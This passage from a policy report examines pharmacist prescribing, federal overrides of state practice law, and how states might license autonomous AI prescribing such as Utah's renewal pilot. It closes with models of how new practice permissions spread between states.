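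Pharmacists who prescribe also have a conflict of interest, because they can sell the drugs they prescribe. Idaho's board replied that doctors there may sell drugs too, and that the state has more doctors' dispensing outlets than retail pharmacies. The board can discipline pharmacists who promote unnecessary treatment. Doctors, in turn, have a financial interest in keeping pharmacists from prescribing, but their clinical worries may still be right.

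The Washington State Medical Association had a different objection to the original proposal, which would have let the pharmacy commission decide what pharmacists could prescribe. Its *Share Your Opposition to Expanded Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* (2025) said the association knew of no precedent in the state for delegating so much control over scope of practice. Idaho's legislators had delegated that control because they were tired of voting on one drug at a time.

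Many legislatures still accept these arguments. The American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reported in April that bills to let pharmacists test and treat patients had failed in Washington and Tennessee. But pharmacists keep trying. By July, NASPA, an alliance of state pharmacy associations, had tracked 141 bills on pharmacists' scope of practice and pay.

### Few pharmacists use the power

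Even when a state lets pharmacists prescribe, most may not take up the power. In 1993, New Mexico created an advanced type of pharmacist who, after extra training, can prescribe a wide range of drugs under a doctor's supervision. California, Montana and North Carolina later created similar roles. Joffe and Singer report that fewer than 10% of pharmacists in each of the four states have qualified, and suggest that most don't think the extra training is worth the time and money.

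Even pharmacies that had prepared to treat patients saw few of them. Akers and colleagues trained 175 pharmacists at 46 Washington pharmacies to treat minor illnesses. Four of the five participating companies reported their total use, which was 977 patients in three years. If those four ran about 40 of the pharmacies, each pharmacy saw an average of roughly eight patients a year.

Payment is a large part of the problem. Patients in the Washington study paid $19 to $30 themselves because the pharmacies did not bill insurers, although the state had recently allowed it. A patient whose insurance covers a doctor's visit may have little reason to pay a pharmacist instead. Insurers have since become more likely to pay, often because states require it. Forty-three states now have some way of paying pharmacists for clinical services, and 16 have made major changes since 2024, according to the University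 of Iowa College of Pharmacy (2026). A 2025 Hawaii law requires insurers to pay pharmacists the same as other providers for services within their scope, according to NCPA (2026), which represents independent pharmacies. However, Congress left a bill to cover pharmacists' testing and treatment out of its 2026 spending act, according to Pharmacy Times (2026).

Equipment and time matter too. Only about 28% of American pharmacies had the federal certificate for simple tests in 2020, so most could not have tested anyone for flu or strep throat. Vaccination, which is quick, routine and usually covered by insurance, is the exception to low use.

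### What is known about safety

The Washington study is one of the few that measured what happened to patients after a pharmacist treated them. The researchers phoned 496 patients 30 days later and asked whether they had needed more care. They compared the answers with insurance claims from 84,555 people who had gone to a doctor's office, an urgent care centre or an emergency room with the same conditions.

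Patients who started at a pharmacy were no more likely to need further care than those who started at traditional sites, such as doctor's offices and emergency rooms, within the margin the researchers had set. Of 151 people treated for urinary infections at a pharmacy, 4% sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 9% of those who started at a doctor's office. Care at the traditional sites cost a median of $278 more, but much of that difference came from emergency rooms. Care at a doctor's office cost $96 more than care at a pharmacy.

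This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Nobody assigned patients at random, and people with worse symptoms may have gone straight to a doctor. Patients' own reports are hard to compare with insurance claims. The researchers would also have accepted a return rate up to 20 percentage points higher at pharmacies, such as 29% if 10% of doctors' patients came back. Contraception and urinary infections made up 330 of the 496 cases, so there were few cases of most other conditions. Only seven people had bites, and one later went to an emergency room.

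Randomised trials of pharmacists' care are more rigorous, but they are better evidence for pharmacists working in a team with doctors than for one prescribing alone in a shop. Akers and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials with 2,060 patients, which found fewer hospital stays when pharmacists directed care or shared it with others.

By mid-2020, two years after Idaho's new rules began, nobody had raised a safety concern with the pharmacy board. But complaints are a poor way to find missed diagnoses, and Adams was reporting on his own board's policy. The evidence that the reform improved access is better. In *The pharmacist will see you now*, Shakya, Plemmons and colleagues (2025) estimated from Medicare drug claims that about three more patients per pharmacist promptly got asthma inhalers or needles for insulin pens. That gain is modest, and the estimate does not show whether the patients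 ended up healthier.

Pharmacist prescribing looks safe for simple conditions with clear rules about when to refer. Much less is known about pharmacists who diagnose a wider range of illnesses without a doctor.

### Alberta and the United Kingdom

Britain let pharmacists prescribe in two steps. From 2003, a pharmacist who had taken a course could carry out a treatment plan for a patient a doctor had already diagnosed. From 2006, pharmacists could qualify to prescribe independently, and they can now prescribe almost any drug. Uptake was slow at first, but the number of independent prescribers rose from 4,313 in October 2016 to 17,434 in October 2023. By then, 27.5% of pharmacists had some power to prescribe, according to Joffe and Singer.

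Alberta's law also dates from 2006. Pharmacists there can change a dose, substitute a similar drug or prescribe in an emergency, and those with the right training can start new treatments independently. Other Canadian provinces have been slower. Ontario began letting pharmacists treat 13 common conditions in 2023, 17 years after Alberta's much broader law. After the change, 4,233 Ontario pharmacies wrote 255,625 prescriptions in six months, about 60 each. Pharmacies in the Washington study treated far fewer people in three years.

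The British figures suggest that low use need not be permanent, and that a national decision avoids much of the delay between jurisdictions seen in both Canada and the United States.

### The same ladder for AI

Renewals are the natural first step for software, as they were for pharmacists. A renewal usually meets the first of Idaho's four conditions because the patient already has a diagnosis. Doctronic's contract in Utah also resembles a collaborative agreement, since a doctor is named as the prescriber and the software follows a written plan. Pharmacists often struggled to find a doctor who would sign such an agreement, but an AI company can hire a doctor, so finding one should be easier wherever the state lets doctors delegate to software.

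The next step would be a list of conditions the software may treat. Idaho's conditions for pharmacists would suit software fairly well too, since they favour minor illnesses and simple tests. Nolla's acne pilot in Utah is an early example, although doctors still review every case. Who writes the list would matter as much as how well the software performs. Doctors held three of the seven seats on Florida's committee, and the resulting list was too cautious to be much use. Most of Utah's medical board has already objected to renewals, so a list that needed its approval would probably be very short.

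General prescribing authority is much harder to transfer to software. A standard-of-care rule judges pharmacists against a reasonable colleague with similar education, training and experience, and there is no such colleague to compare software with. A state could compare it with a competent doctor, which would be a demanding test, or with other software, which might be far too easy. The state would also need a substitute for discipline, because suspending a widely used program, unlike suspending one pharmacist, could leave thousands of patients without care.

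States that trust pharmacists more may be quicker to consider AI. Idaho and Iowa, which have both adopted standard-of-care rules for pharmacists, were also the two states with bills to license AI medical services in 2026. The Cicero Institute, whose model act influenced those bills, also campaigns for pharmacists in papers such as *Unlocking Pharmacist Innovation*. But both AI bills failed, so trust in pharmacists has not yet been enough to get such a bill passed.

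Pharmacists were short of time, pay and equipment, so each new power affected few patients at first, and states had years to notice problems. Software would not have those limits, but states can slow its spread by capping how many patients a company may treat before the next review, as Utah's contract does in its early phases.

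## When does the federal government override state practice rules?

Congress has never created a national medical licence. The federal government has instead changed who may treat whom through narrower powers over emergencies, its own staff, dangerous drugs and Medicare payments. Only the powers over emergencies and federal staff have let clinicians do things that a state forbids.

| Route | Example | Effect on state law |
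|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Pharmacists giving COVID-19 vaccines | Overrides it while the order lasts |
| Federal employment | Veterans Affairs clinicians treating patients by video | Overrides it for federal staff |
| Drug control | In-person visits before controlled drugs | Leaves it in place and adds a federal condition |
| Payment | Medicare's supervision rule for nurse anaesthetists | Leaves it in place but affects whether anyone can afford to use it |

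No federal rule yet lets AI treat patients where state law forbids it. But each of these routes could affect AI, and Congress has drafts that would use the last one.

### Pharmacists and the PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the federal health secretary issue a declaration about a disease or other threat that is, or might become, an emergency. The declaration shields those who make or give the covered vaccines, drugs and tests from most lawsuits. It can also name groups of people who may give them, and the Act overrides conflicting state laws.

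In April 2020 the health department used this power to let pharmacists order and give COVID-19 tests. In May its lawyers advised that states could not use their licensing laws to stop them. In September, months before a COVID-19 vaccine was available, the department said that pharmacists could order and give one to anyone aged three or over. States largely complied, so courts rarely had to rule on the lawyers' reading of the Act.

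The federal government took a further step with Paxlovid, a pill for COVID-19. The FDA's emergency authorisation at first let only doctors, advanced practice nurses and physician assistants prescribe it. In July 2022 the agency added pharmacists, if they had health records less than a year old to check the patient's kidneys and liver, and a full list of the patient's medicines, because Paxlovid interacts with many common drugs. Without that information, the pharmacist had to refer the patient to someone else. The American Medical Association objected that safe prescribing requires knowing the patient's history. The FDA's conditions are stricter than Utah's for Doctronic, which can recommend a renewal without seeing the patient's health record.

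After the emergency, states kept much more of pharmacists' power to vaccinate than of their power to prescribe. Several passed their own laws to let pharmacists vaccinate more age groups, or to let pharmacy technicians give the injections. In December 2024, the federal health department also extended its own permission for COVID-19 and flu vaccines to the end of 2029. But in 2024 most states still did not let pharmacists test for and treat common infections on their own. The emergency seems to have sped up change mainly where states already accepted it.

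A future declaration could conceivably cover AI. The Act's definition of a "person" includes companies, so in a pandemic the secretary might authorize the operators of prescribing software to supply an antiviral. States could not then use their practice acts to stop them. But the permission would cover only the products in the declaration and would end with it. The Act would also protect the operators from lawsuits, which is the opposite of what Utah's draft law proposes.

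### Veterans Affairs and its own clinicians

Clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) have long been able to work at any VA hospital or clinic in the country on a licence from any one state. Video visits were riskier, because a VA psychiatrist who treated a veteran at home in another state might face discipline there for unlicensed practice. Because of that risk, some VA hospitals did not let their staff make such visits.

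A VA rule that took effect in June 2018 lets the department's clinicians treat veterans by telehealth wherever either of them is, and expressly overrides conflicting state laws. Congress wrote the same permission into statute that month. The rule covers VA employees but not the private doctors whom the VA pays to see veterans. More than 900,000 veterans used VA telehealth in the 2019 fiscal year, 17% more than the year before, although use was already growing.

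The VA has also overridden state limits on scope of practice. A December 2016 rule allows most of its advanced practice nurses to work without a doctor's oversight, even in states that require it.

States may have been able to tolerate the rule because the VA's clinicians are easier to hold accountable than most out-of-state doctors. The VA checks their credentials and can dismiss them, and an injured veteran can file a claim against the United States. These safeguards answer the two main objections to interstate telehealth, that out-of-state doctors are hard to discipline and that patients have no recourse.

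The VA could probably use autonomous AI without asking any state, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress lets them. It would need a new rule, since its telehealth rule covers only people with a state licence. With about nine million veterans enrolled, the VA could offer such a service to more people than live in most states. A good record there would give states evidence about autonomous AI, but a private company could not claim the VA's immunity from state law.

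### The in-person rule for controlled drugs

Federal law treats drugs that people can misuse, such as opioids and stimulants, as controlled substances, and a clinician needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe them. Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 made it illegal to prescribe controlled substances online without at least one in-person examination.

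The Act included seven exceptions for telemedicine. One was a special registration for clinicians, which DEA was supposed to design. DEA took 18 years to do so, even though Congress set a deadline in 2018. In March 2020 DEA used another exception, for public health emergencies, to suspend the in-person requirement. In 2023 it proposed bringing much of the requirement back and received more than 38,000 comments. It then extended the suspension four times, most recently to 31 December 2026.

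DEA finally published a permanent system on 2 December 2026. *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates two registrations for clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. One covers lower-risk drugs, including many sleeping pills and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The other also covers drugs such as stimulants and is for certain specialists, including psychiatrists, neurologists and cancer doctors.

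The old in-person rule won't return when the new system takes effect on 1 January 2027. Temporary permission lasts until 15 August, and clinicians who apply by then can keep prescribing while DEA considers their applications. DEA expects to start taking applications by mid-June, according to *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026).

Clinicians with these registrations still need a licence or another form of permission from each state where they have patients, and must follow the law of both their own state and the patient's. They also need a further DEA registration for each of those states, at $55 per state every three years, so a psychiatrist with patients in ten states would pay DEA $550 for the state registrations. Kuntz explains that DEA dropped some of its stricter proposals. These would have capped telemedicine at half of a clinician's prescriptions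 for the most tightly controlled drugs and required the clinician and patient to be in the same state.

The suspension outlived almost all the states' pandemic waivers. One agency could extend it by rule, whereas most states needed a legislative vote to keep theirs. By 2023 many patients were also getting their medicines under it, so ending it would have cut people off from treatment.

An AI prescriber would need permission from both DEA and a state to prescribe controlled drugs, because DEA registers only state-authorised practitioners. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Attorney General could not use federal drug law to stop Oregon doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide, which the state allowed. So federal drug law lets the government block certain prescriptions but does not give it general control of medicine.

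DEA had also proposed registering telemedicine platforms, which would have been the closest equivalent to registering a company that runs AI, but it has dropped that idea for now. Doctronic's Utah pilot excludes controlled drugs, so the company does not need a DEA registration for it.

### Medicare decides who gets paid

Medicare generally pays clinicians only for work that their state allows, and it often adds conditions of its own. A state can therefore permit work that few hospitals can afford to do without Medicare payment.

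For example, some states let nurse anaesthetists, who are nurses with advanced training in anaesthesia, work without a doctor's supervision. Medicare required hospitals to provide that supervision anyway, and few hospitals can do without Medicare. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration issued a rule leaving the question to the states. The Bush administration suspended that rule and replaced it in November with a compromise, which let a governor opt the state out of the requirement by writing to the Medicare agency after consulting the state's medical and nursing boards.

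Iowa was the first state to opt out of the federal supervision requirement, in December 2001, and about half the states have now done so. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) used Medicare records from 1999 to 2005 to compare states that had opted out with others, and found no rise in deaths or complications after states opted out. The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the research, and hospitals may have given the nurses easier cases. The remaining states have kept the federal requirement despite this evidence.

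Medicare already pays for at least one AI that acts alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. Medicare has had a national rate for the test since 2022. The clinic bills for the test, and the AI needs no licence. This weakens a claim in the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) that insurers have no way to reimburse AI care without state licensing, because a company can be paid through a clinic that buys its product. But IDx-DR only decides whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist. Cicero's argument is stronger for a company like Doctronic, which treats patients directly and charges them $4.

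The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill in Congress, would put certain FDA-cleared AI devices into a special payment category for hospital outpatient care for at least five years (Iversen, 2025, *New bill aims to streamline Medicare reimbursement for AI-enabled medical devices*).

Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee, has gone further with a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, announced on 29 October 2026. It would set up a trial in which Medicare pays for AI that does clinical work unaided, the kind that Utah's draft law would keep in its sandbox, according to Nonalgorithmic. Comments closed on 1 December. The draft is still a long way from law, and Medicare bills normally go through the Finance Committee, where Cassidy also sits.

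Medicare often tests services this way. It is paying for virtual diabetes prevention programmes on a trial basis from 2026 to 2029, according to the American Medical Association. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recognises the programmes that qualify, so Medicare does not need each state to approve them. A test of AI could work the same way, with the FDA or another body deciding which systems qualify.

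The effect of Cassidy's test would depend largely on whether it also required the patient's state to allow the AI to practice. If it did, Medicare money would go only to states that allowed autonomous practice, and companies and hospitals elsewhere would have a strong reason to lobby for the same permission. If it did not, Medicare might offer to pay for care that was illegal where the patient lived, and that care would remain illegal unless Congress also overrode the state's practice act.

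*At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) reports that clinical AI has become a top strategic priority for the Medicare agency. Of the four routes, payment looks the most likely to lead states to change their rules on AI, because it requires neither an emergency nor a dispute over who licenses medicine.

### A bill to let AI prescribe

Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law", and leaves states to decide who that is. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would add AI to the definition. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and it would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill requires both conditions, though LaRocco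 and colleagues describe them as alternatives.

H.R. 238 would therefore leave every state free to refuse to let AI prescribe, and it might make things harder in a permissive state. The law firm Quarles warns in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that the bill could displace state programmes like Utah's. Under the bill, Doctronic's software would need FDA approval, which the company has not said it is seeking. It would also need authority under state law to prescribe each drug, and Utah's promise not to enforce its licensing rules might not count as that authority.

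The bill has little chance for now. Schweikert introduced a similar one in January 2023, and it never left committee, as Good Morning America reported. The current version was still in committee in April 2026 and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to introduce it again.

### Is it a device or a practitioner?

Without a new law, the legal position of autonomous AI depends on the unresolved question of whether a state can license software as a practitioner when federal law would classify the same software as a medical device.

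Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that former FDA chief counsel Lowell Schiller thinks this may be right for renewals. The model bills from the Cicero Institute and ALEC build on the same idea. If the company is the licensed provider, the software is how it practises, not a product it sells.

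Federal law offers some support for this. The federal device statute does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient. Under the FDA's own regulations, federal device law does not displace state licensing of the healing professions. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice are also exempt from registering as manufacturers, and a company with an AI provider's licence could argue that this exemption covers it.

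Federal law defines a device by its purpose, so software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical software, but mainly software that advises a professional who can check the reasoning behind the advice. In the later phases of the Utah pilot, nobody would check the AI's decision before the patient got the drug. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the pilot meets the FDA's definition of a device, but still favors licensing AI under national standards.

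The protection for practitioners also covers only devices that are legally on the market. It lets a doctor use an approved device in an unapproved way, but not a device that needed FDA clearance and never got it.

Courts have rejected a similar argument about drugs. In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), a Colorado clinic took stem cells from patients' bone marrow, processed them and injected them back. Its doctors argued that this was medical practice, which only the state could regulate. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that the processed cells were a drug and that doctors who make a drug must follow federal drug law. A court could easily treat a company's prescribing software the same way.

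The federal side seems to have the stronger legal argument. A state can probably license the service, but it can't exempt the software from federal law. A licence might also be a weak substitute for FDA review. Under the September 2026 version of the Cicero model act, a company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement if the state didn't decide within 90 days, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

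In practice, Utah's side is winning because the FDA has not stepped in. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. The FDA told the AP that it had authorised no AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation, which The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* also reports. These statements show the FDA's attitude, but it has not ruled that the software is outside its powers.

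The FDA's restraint matters because almost nobody else can enforce the device rules. Private parties cannot sue under them, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review the agency's decision not to act. So a state's permission is enough while the FDA holds back. But the agency could change its mind after one serious injury or a change of leadership, and a company operating in ten states could then face enforcement in all of them at once.

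The FDA has not settled on a long-term approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI in patient care (Reuter 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, responded by asking for sandboxes that federal and state regulators would run together (Pennic 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Companies would then not have to rely on the FDA's silence, and the agency would see the results of state pilots directly.

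Approval as a device could also help companies in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. A developer whose autonomous software passed that review would probably argue that federal law blocks the malpractice claims Utah's draft law would allow. Most AI devices go through a lighter review, which usually leaves patients free to sue.

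### The campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI in general. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Under the order, states with those laws could lose some broadband funding.

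An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also asked Congress for a statute. Under its legislative framework, federal law would displace state AI laws (pre-emption), and Senator Marsha Blackburn has published a draft bill (Baker Donelson, *Federal AI Framework and Trump America AI Act*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released another draft, which would set national standards to avoid a state-by-state approach (Hooper Lundy, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Release Draft Great American AI Act*).

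By November 2026 none of this had produced a comprehensive federal framework, and states had kept legislating. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of the year, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops standards, told hospitals to expect a patchwork of rules for the next one to two years.

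Pre-emption might do less for autonomous AI than its supporters hope. If Congress pre-empted the Illinois law on AI therapy, Illinois would still have a law against practising therapy without a licence. Practice acts apply to everyone and mostly predate AI, so a statute aimed at "AI laws" might not cover them. To open every state to AI clinicians, Congress would have to say that software may practise without a state licence, and neither H.R. 238 nor Cassidy's draft is known to do this. A broad statute could even hurt permissive states, because Utah's definitions of meaningful review and the accompanying rules are also AI laws.

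Federal agencies are also removing some of their own rules, which leaves more for states to decide. From 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to get that information before they use a tool.

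## How fast do new practice permissions spread between states?

New practice permissions have taken from a few years to about four decades to reach half of the states, and some have stalled after a handful. Based on that record, by the end of 2036 between 10 and 29 states might let software renew prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one, and perhaps 2 to 13 might let it diagnose patients and start new treatments alone.

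These ranges are based on how often similar changes happened in the past, and they assume that Congress leaves the decision to the states. They are wide because the early spread of a permission is a poor guide to its later spread.

### Why one state follows another

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied how smoking restrictions spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It found evidence of learning, competition, imitation and coercion, four mechanisms that also occur in licensing.

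In policy learning, a government adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere. *A History of Scope Expansion in Optometry* (Amos and Goss, 2024) describes how an optometry college and a regional association brought around 100 guests a year from 12 southern states to the college for about ten years. The programme was meant to teach legislators how optometrists could use drugs, and its teachers wanted the law to change.

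Economic competition can lead a state to adopt a policy. If hospitals in a neighboring state can hire faster because that state belongs to the nurse compact, a state outside the compact has a reason to join. Competition can also discourage adoption when a state expects to lose business as a result.

Imitation means copying a government because of who it is, without much regard for results. Shipan and Volden compare it to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. West Virginia may be an example, since its 2025 law lets pharmacists prescribe under the same four conditions as Idaho's, according to the American Medical Association's *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025). But the matching text doesn't show whether legislators studied Idaho's results or just borrowed its wording.

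Coercion comes from a higher level of government, as when federal officials overrode state limits on pharmacists during the pandemic.

In the smoking study, the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they inferred it from how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a restriction. They thought this reasonable because research had shown that smoking laws worked and cities rarely repealed them. The same inference would be much less reasonable for AI, because no software in Utah's renewal pilot has yet acted alone, so other states have no results of autonomous renewals to learn from. A state that copied Utah now would mostly be imitating it or competing for the same companies.

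States used to follow their neighbours in adopting policies, but since about 2000 they have been more likely to follow states led by the same party. Policies have also spread faster over that period. Permission for AI clinicians could therefore spread quickly among states led by one party and then stop.

### Ten permissions compared

The last column of the table gives the average yearly adoption rate. This is the number of states that adopted a permission divided by the total years states spent without it after the first adoption. Five adoptions over 500 such years would be 1% a year. Most of the rates are approximate.

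| Permission | First state | 10 states | 25 states | Now | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optometrists: drugs for eye examinations | 1971 | 1976 | 1979 | 50 | 10% |
| Optometrists: drugs for treatment | 1976 | 1986 | 1989 | 50 | 7% |
| Optometrists: laser procedures | 1998 | 2022 | Not reached | About 16 | 1% |
| Nurse practitioners: independent practice | 1980s | About 2004 | 2022 | 27 | 2% |
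| Nurse compact | 1999 | 2001 | 2015 | 43, with territories | 6% |
| Doctors' compact | 2015 | 2015 | 2017–2022 | 43 | 15% |
| Pharmacists: contraceptives without an agreement | 2016 | 2020 or 2021 | 2024 or 2025 | 27 | 7% |
| Pharmacists: broad prescribing | 2019 | Not reached | Not reached | About 5 | 1% |
| Driverless vehicles | 2011 | Before 2023 | 2024 | 26 | 5% |
| Utah's legal services sandbox | 2020 | Not reached | Not reached | A few | About 1% |

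The doctors' compact spread fastest of the ten changes in the table, but the two compacts are the weakest comparisons for AI because only the other eight gave someone or something a new power.

### Optometrists took three steps

Optometrists test eyesight and prescribe glasses, and for decades they were proud of not using drugs. Some wanted permission to use them long before any state granted it. Amos and Goss trace the first bill to Pennsylvania in 1937, where a doctor in the legislature blocked it. Another bill failed there in 1961, when the optometrists' national association opposed it.

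Rhode Island passed the first law in 1971, allowing optometrists to use drops in eye examinations only. Opponents challenged it twice in one state court and once in the state's supreme court. The law also included no way for members of the optometry board to qualify, so the board had to arrange a test for them. Optometrists could not start qualifying in significant numbers until 1974.

Letting optometrists use drugs to treat disease was a bigger step. West Virginia's legislature did so in 1976 by overriding the governor's veto, 50 votes to 39 in one chamber and 27 to 6 in the other. North Carolina followed in 1977, and the next state was Oklahoma in 1984. Then 22 states passed such laws in six years. Massachusetts was the last, 21 years and five months after West Virginia, according to Healio's *Massachusetts final state to pass TPA legislation* (1997).

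The armed forces may have helped end the long pause. Optometrists had treated eye disease informally during the Vietnam War, and the Army officially allowed it in 1983, followed by the Air Force in 1985 and the Navy in 1988. These dates overlap closely with the rush of state laws, though that does not prove that one caused the other. Veterans Affairs could play a similar part for AI clinicians.

Optometrists next gained permission to use lasers, first in Oklahoma in 1998 and then in Kentucky 13 years later. Twelve states allowed laser use by March 2024. Montana and West Virginia followed in 2025, and the American Medical Association reports that Kansas and Tennessee passed optometric surgery laws in 2026.

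Optometrists, lobbying the same legislatures each time, gained permission at about 10% a year for examination drops, 7% for treatment and 1% for lasers. The laser figure is a little low as a guide to the current rate, which is rising, since nine of the roughly 16 states have acted since 2021. The order also fits the pharmacists' history, so permission for AI to renew prescriptions will probably spread faster than permission to start them.

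States that gave optometrists permission to treat disease also differed in how much they allowed. In early 1997, 11 of these states did not let optometrists treat glaucoma, according to Healio (1997). Optometrists wrote less than 5% of prescriptions for eye drugs in 1996. After the last state acted, five states still did not let optometrists prescribe oral drugs, and differences between state laws made it hard for optometrists to move between states, according to Healio's *Mass. TPA legislation transformed optometry into a prescribing profession*.

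### Nurse practitioners stopped near half

*State Practice Environment* (2026), from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), defines a "full practice" state as one where all nurse practitioners can diagnose, treat and prescribe drugs, including controlled ones, under the authority of the nursing board alone. Other states require a career-long agreement with a doctor or career-long supervision, or limit where nurse practitioners can do some of their work.

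Alaska, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington adopted the first such laws in the 1980s, and 21 states had them by May 2015, according to Fitzgerald Health Education Associates (2015), a company that trains nurse practitioners. New York and Kansas brought the total to 26 in April 2022, as Daily Nurse reported. The total is now 27, according to Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026).

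Even a popular bill can move slowly. Nebraska's legislature voted unanimously in 2014 to stop requiring nurse practitioners to have career-long agreements with doctors, but the governor vetoed the bill. The change became law in March 2015.

The remaining states do not seem to lack evidence. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* found that letting nurse practitioners practice independently increased visits to them and reduced non-urgent use of emergency departments. Doctors' associations still oppose independent practice, and the states that have held out for 40 years are presumably the ones where doctors have the most influence. A forecast based on the average rate of spread treats the last 23 states as if they were as easy to persuade as the first 27.

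States that grant permission often require a period of supervised work first. The *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) lists periods from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas and Oklahoma. Nine states reported serious problems with the arrangement, such as too few doctors willing to supervise and high fees from some of them.

### Driverless cars and legal services

The permission for driverless vehicles is the only one in the table that a state gives mainly to software. Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011. By June 2023, 23 states let companies put driverless vehicles into service rather than just test them, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the District of Columbia's transport department. Kentucky and South Dakota joined them in 2024 (Route Fifty, *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states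 are getting the rules ready*, 2024), and the total was 26 in April 2026 (MultiState, *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*).

Even this count depends on definitions. Buckley and colleagues list Michigan as allowing driverless service, while Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, lists it as allowing only tests. Anyone counting the states that allow autonomous AI in medicine will have the same problem, because the list will mix waivers, pilots and licences.

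Early momentum behind driverless vehicle laws has weakened. In 2025 legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on driverless vehicles, but only four states and the District of Columbia passed any, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025). Much of that legislation updated definitions or set rules on insurance and permits. In 2026 bills to widen the use of the technology stalled in at least eight states after unions campaigned against them over job losses, road safety and local control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). The eight included New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, where Democrats control the legislatures.

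Utah's sandbox for legal services is a less encouraging precedent. In 2020 the state's supreme court began letting approved companies offer legal help in ways that the ordinary rules forbid, including through software and through firms that lawyers do not own. Like Utah's programme for AI clinicians, it is a sandbox meant to provide cheaper help to people who go without. Few states copied it. If three had done so by now, the rate would be about 1% of states a year. Supreme courts rather than legislatures usually regulate lawyers, so the politics differ, but other states do not always follow when Utah goes first.

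### Two simple models

The simplest model assumes that every state without a permission has the same chance of adopting it each year. If that chance is *p*, the number of states with the permission after *t* years is:

50 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)

If 2% of the states without the permission adopt it each year, about 9 of the 50 have it after ten years, compared with about 28 at 8%. The number of states adopting it falls each year because fewer are left.

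The model fits better than one might expect. An annual rate of 8% gives 28 states after ten years, and pharmacists could prescribe contraceptives in 27 states by that point. A rate of 2% gives 28 states after forty years, and nurse practitioners have full practice authority in 27.

What the model leaves out is that states influence one another. The logistic curve includes this. It assumes that adoption speeds up as more states set an example, then slows as the supply of remaining states runs out, which produces an S shape. If *N* states have the permission, the number that adopt it in the next year is:

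*r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/50)

Here *r* sets the speed. If *r* is 0.4 and two states have adopted the permission, fewer than one more would adopt it in the next year. With 25 adopters, five more would, and with 48, fewer than one more would.

The spread of optometrists' treatment laws looks more like this curve than like a constant rate. States adopted them at a rate of about 0.5% a year from 1976 to 1983, 10% from 1984 to 1989, and 21% from 1990 until the last state acted.

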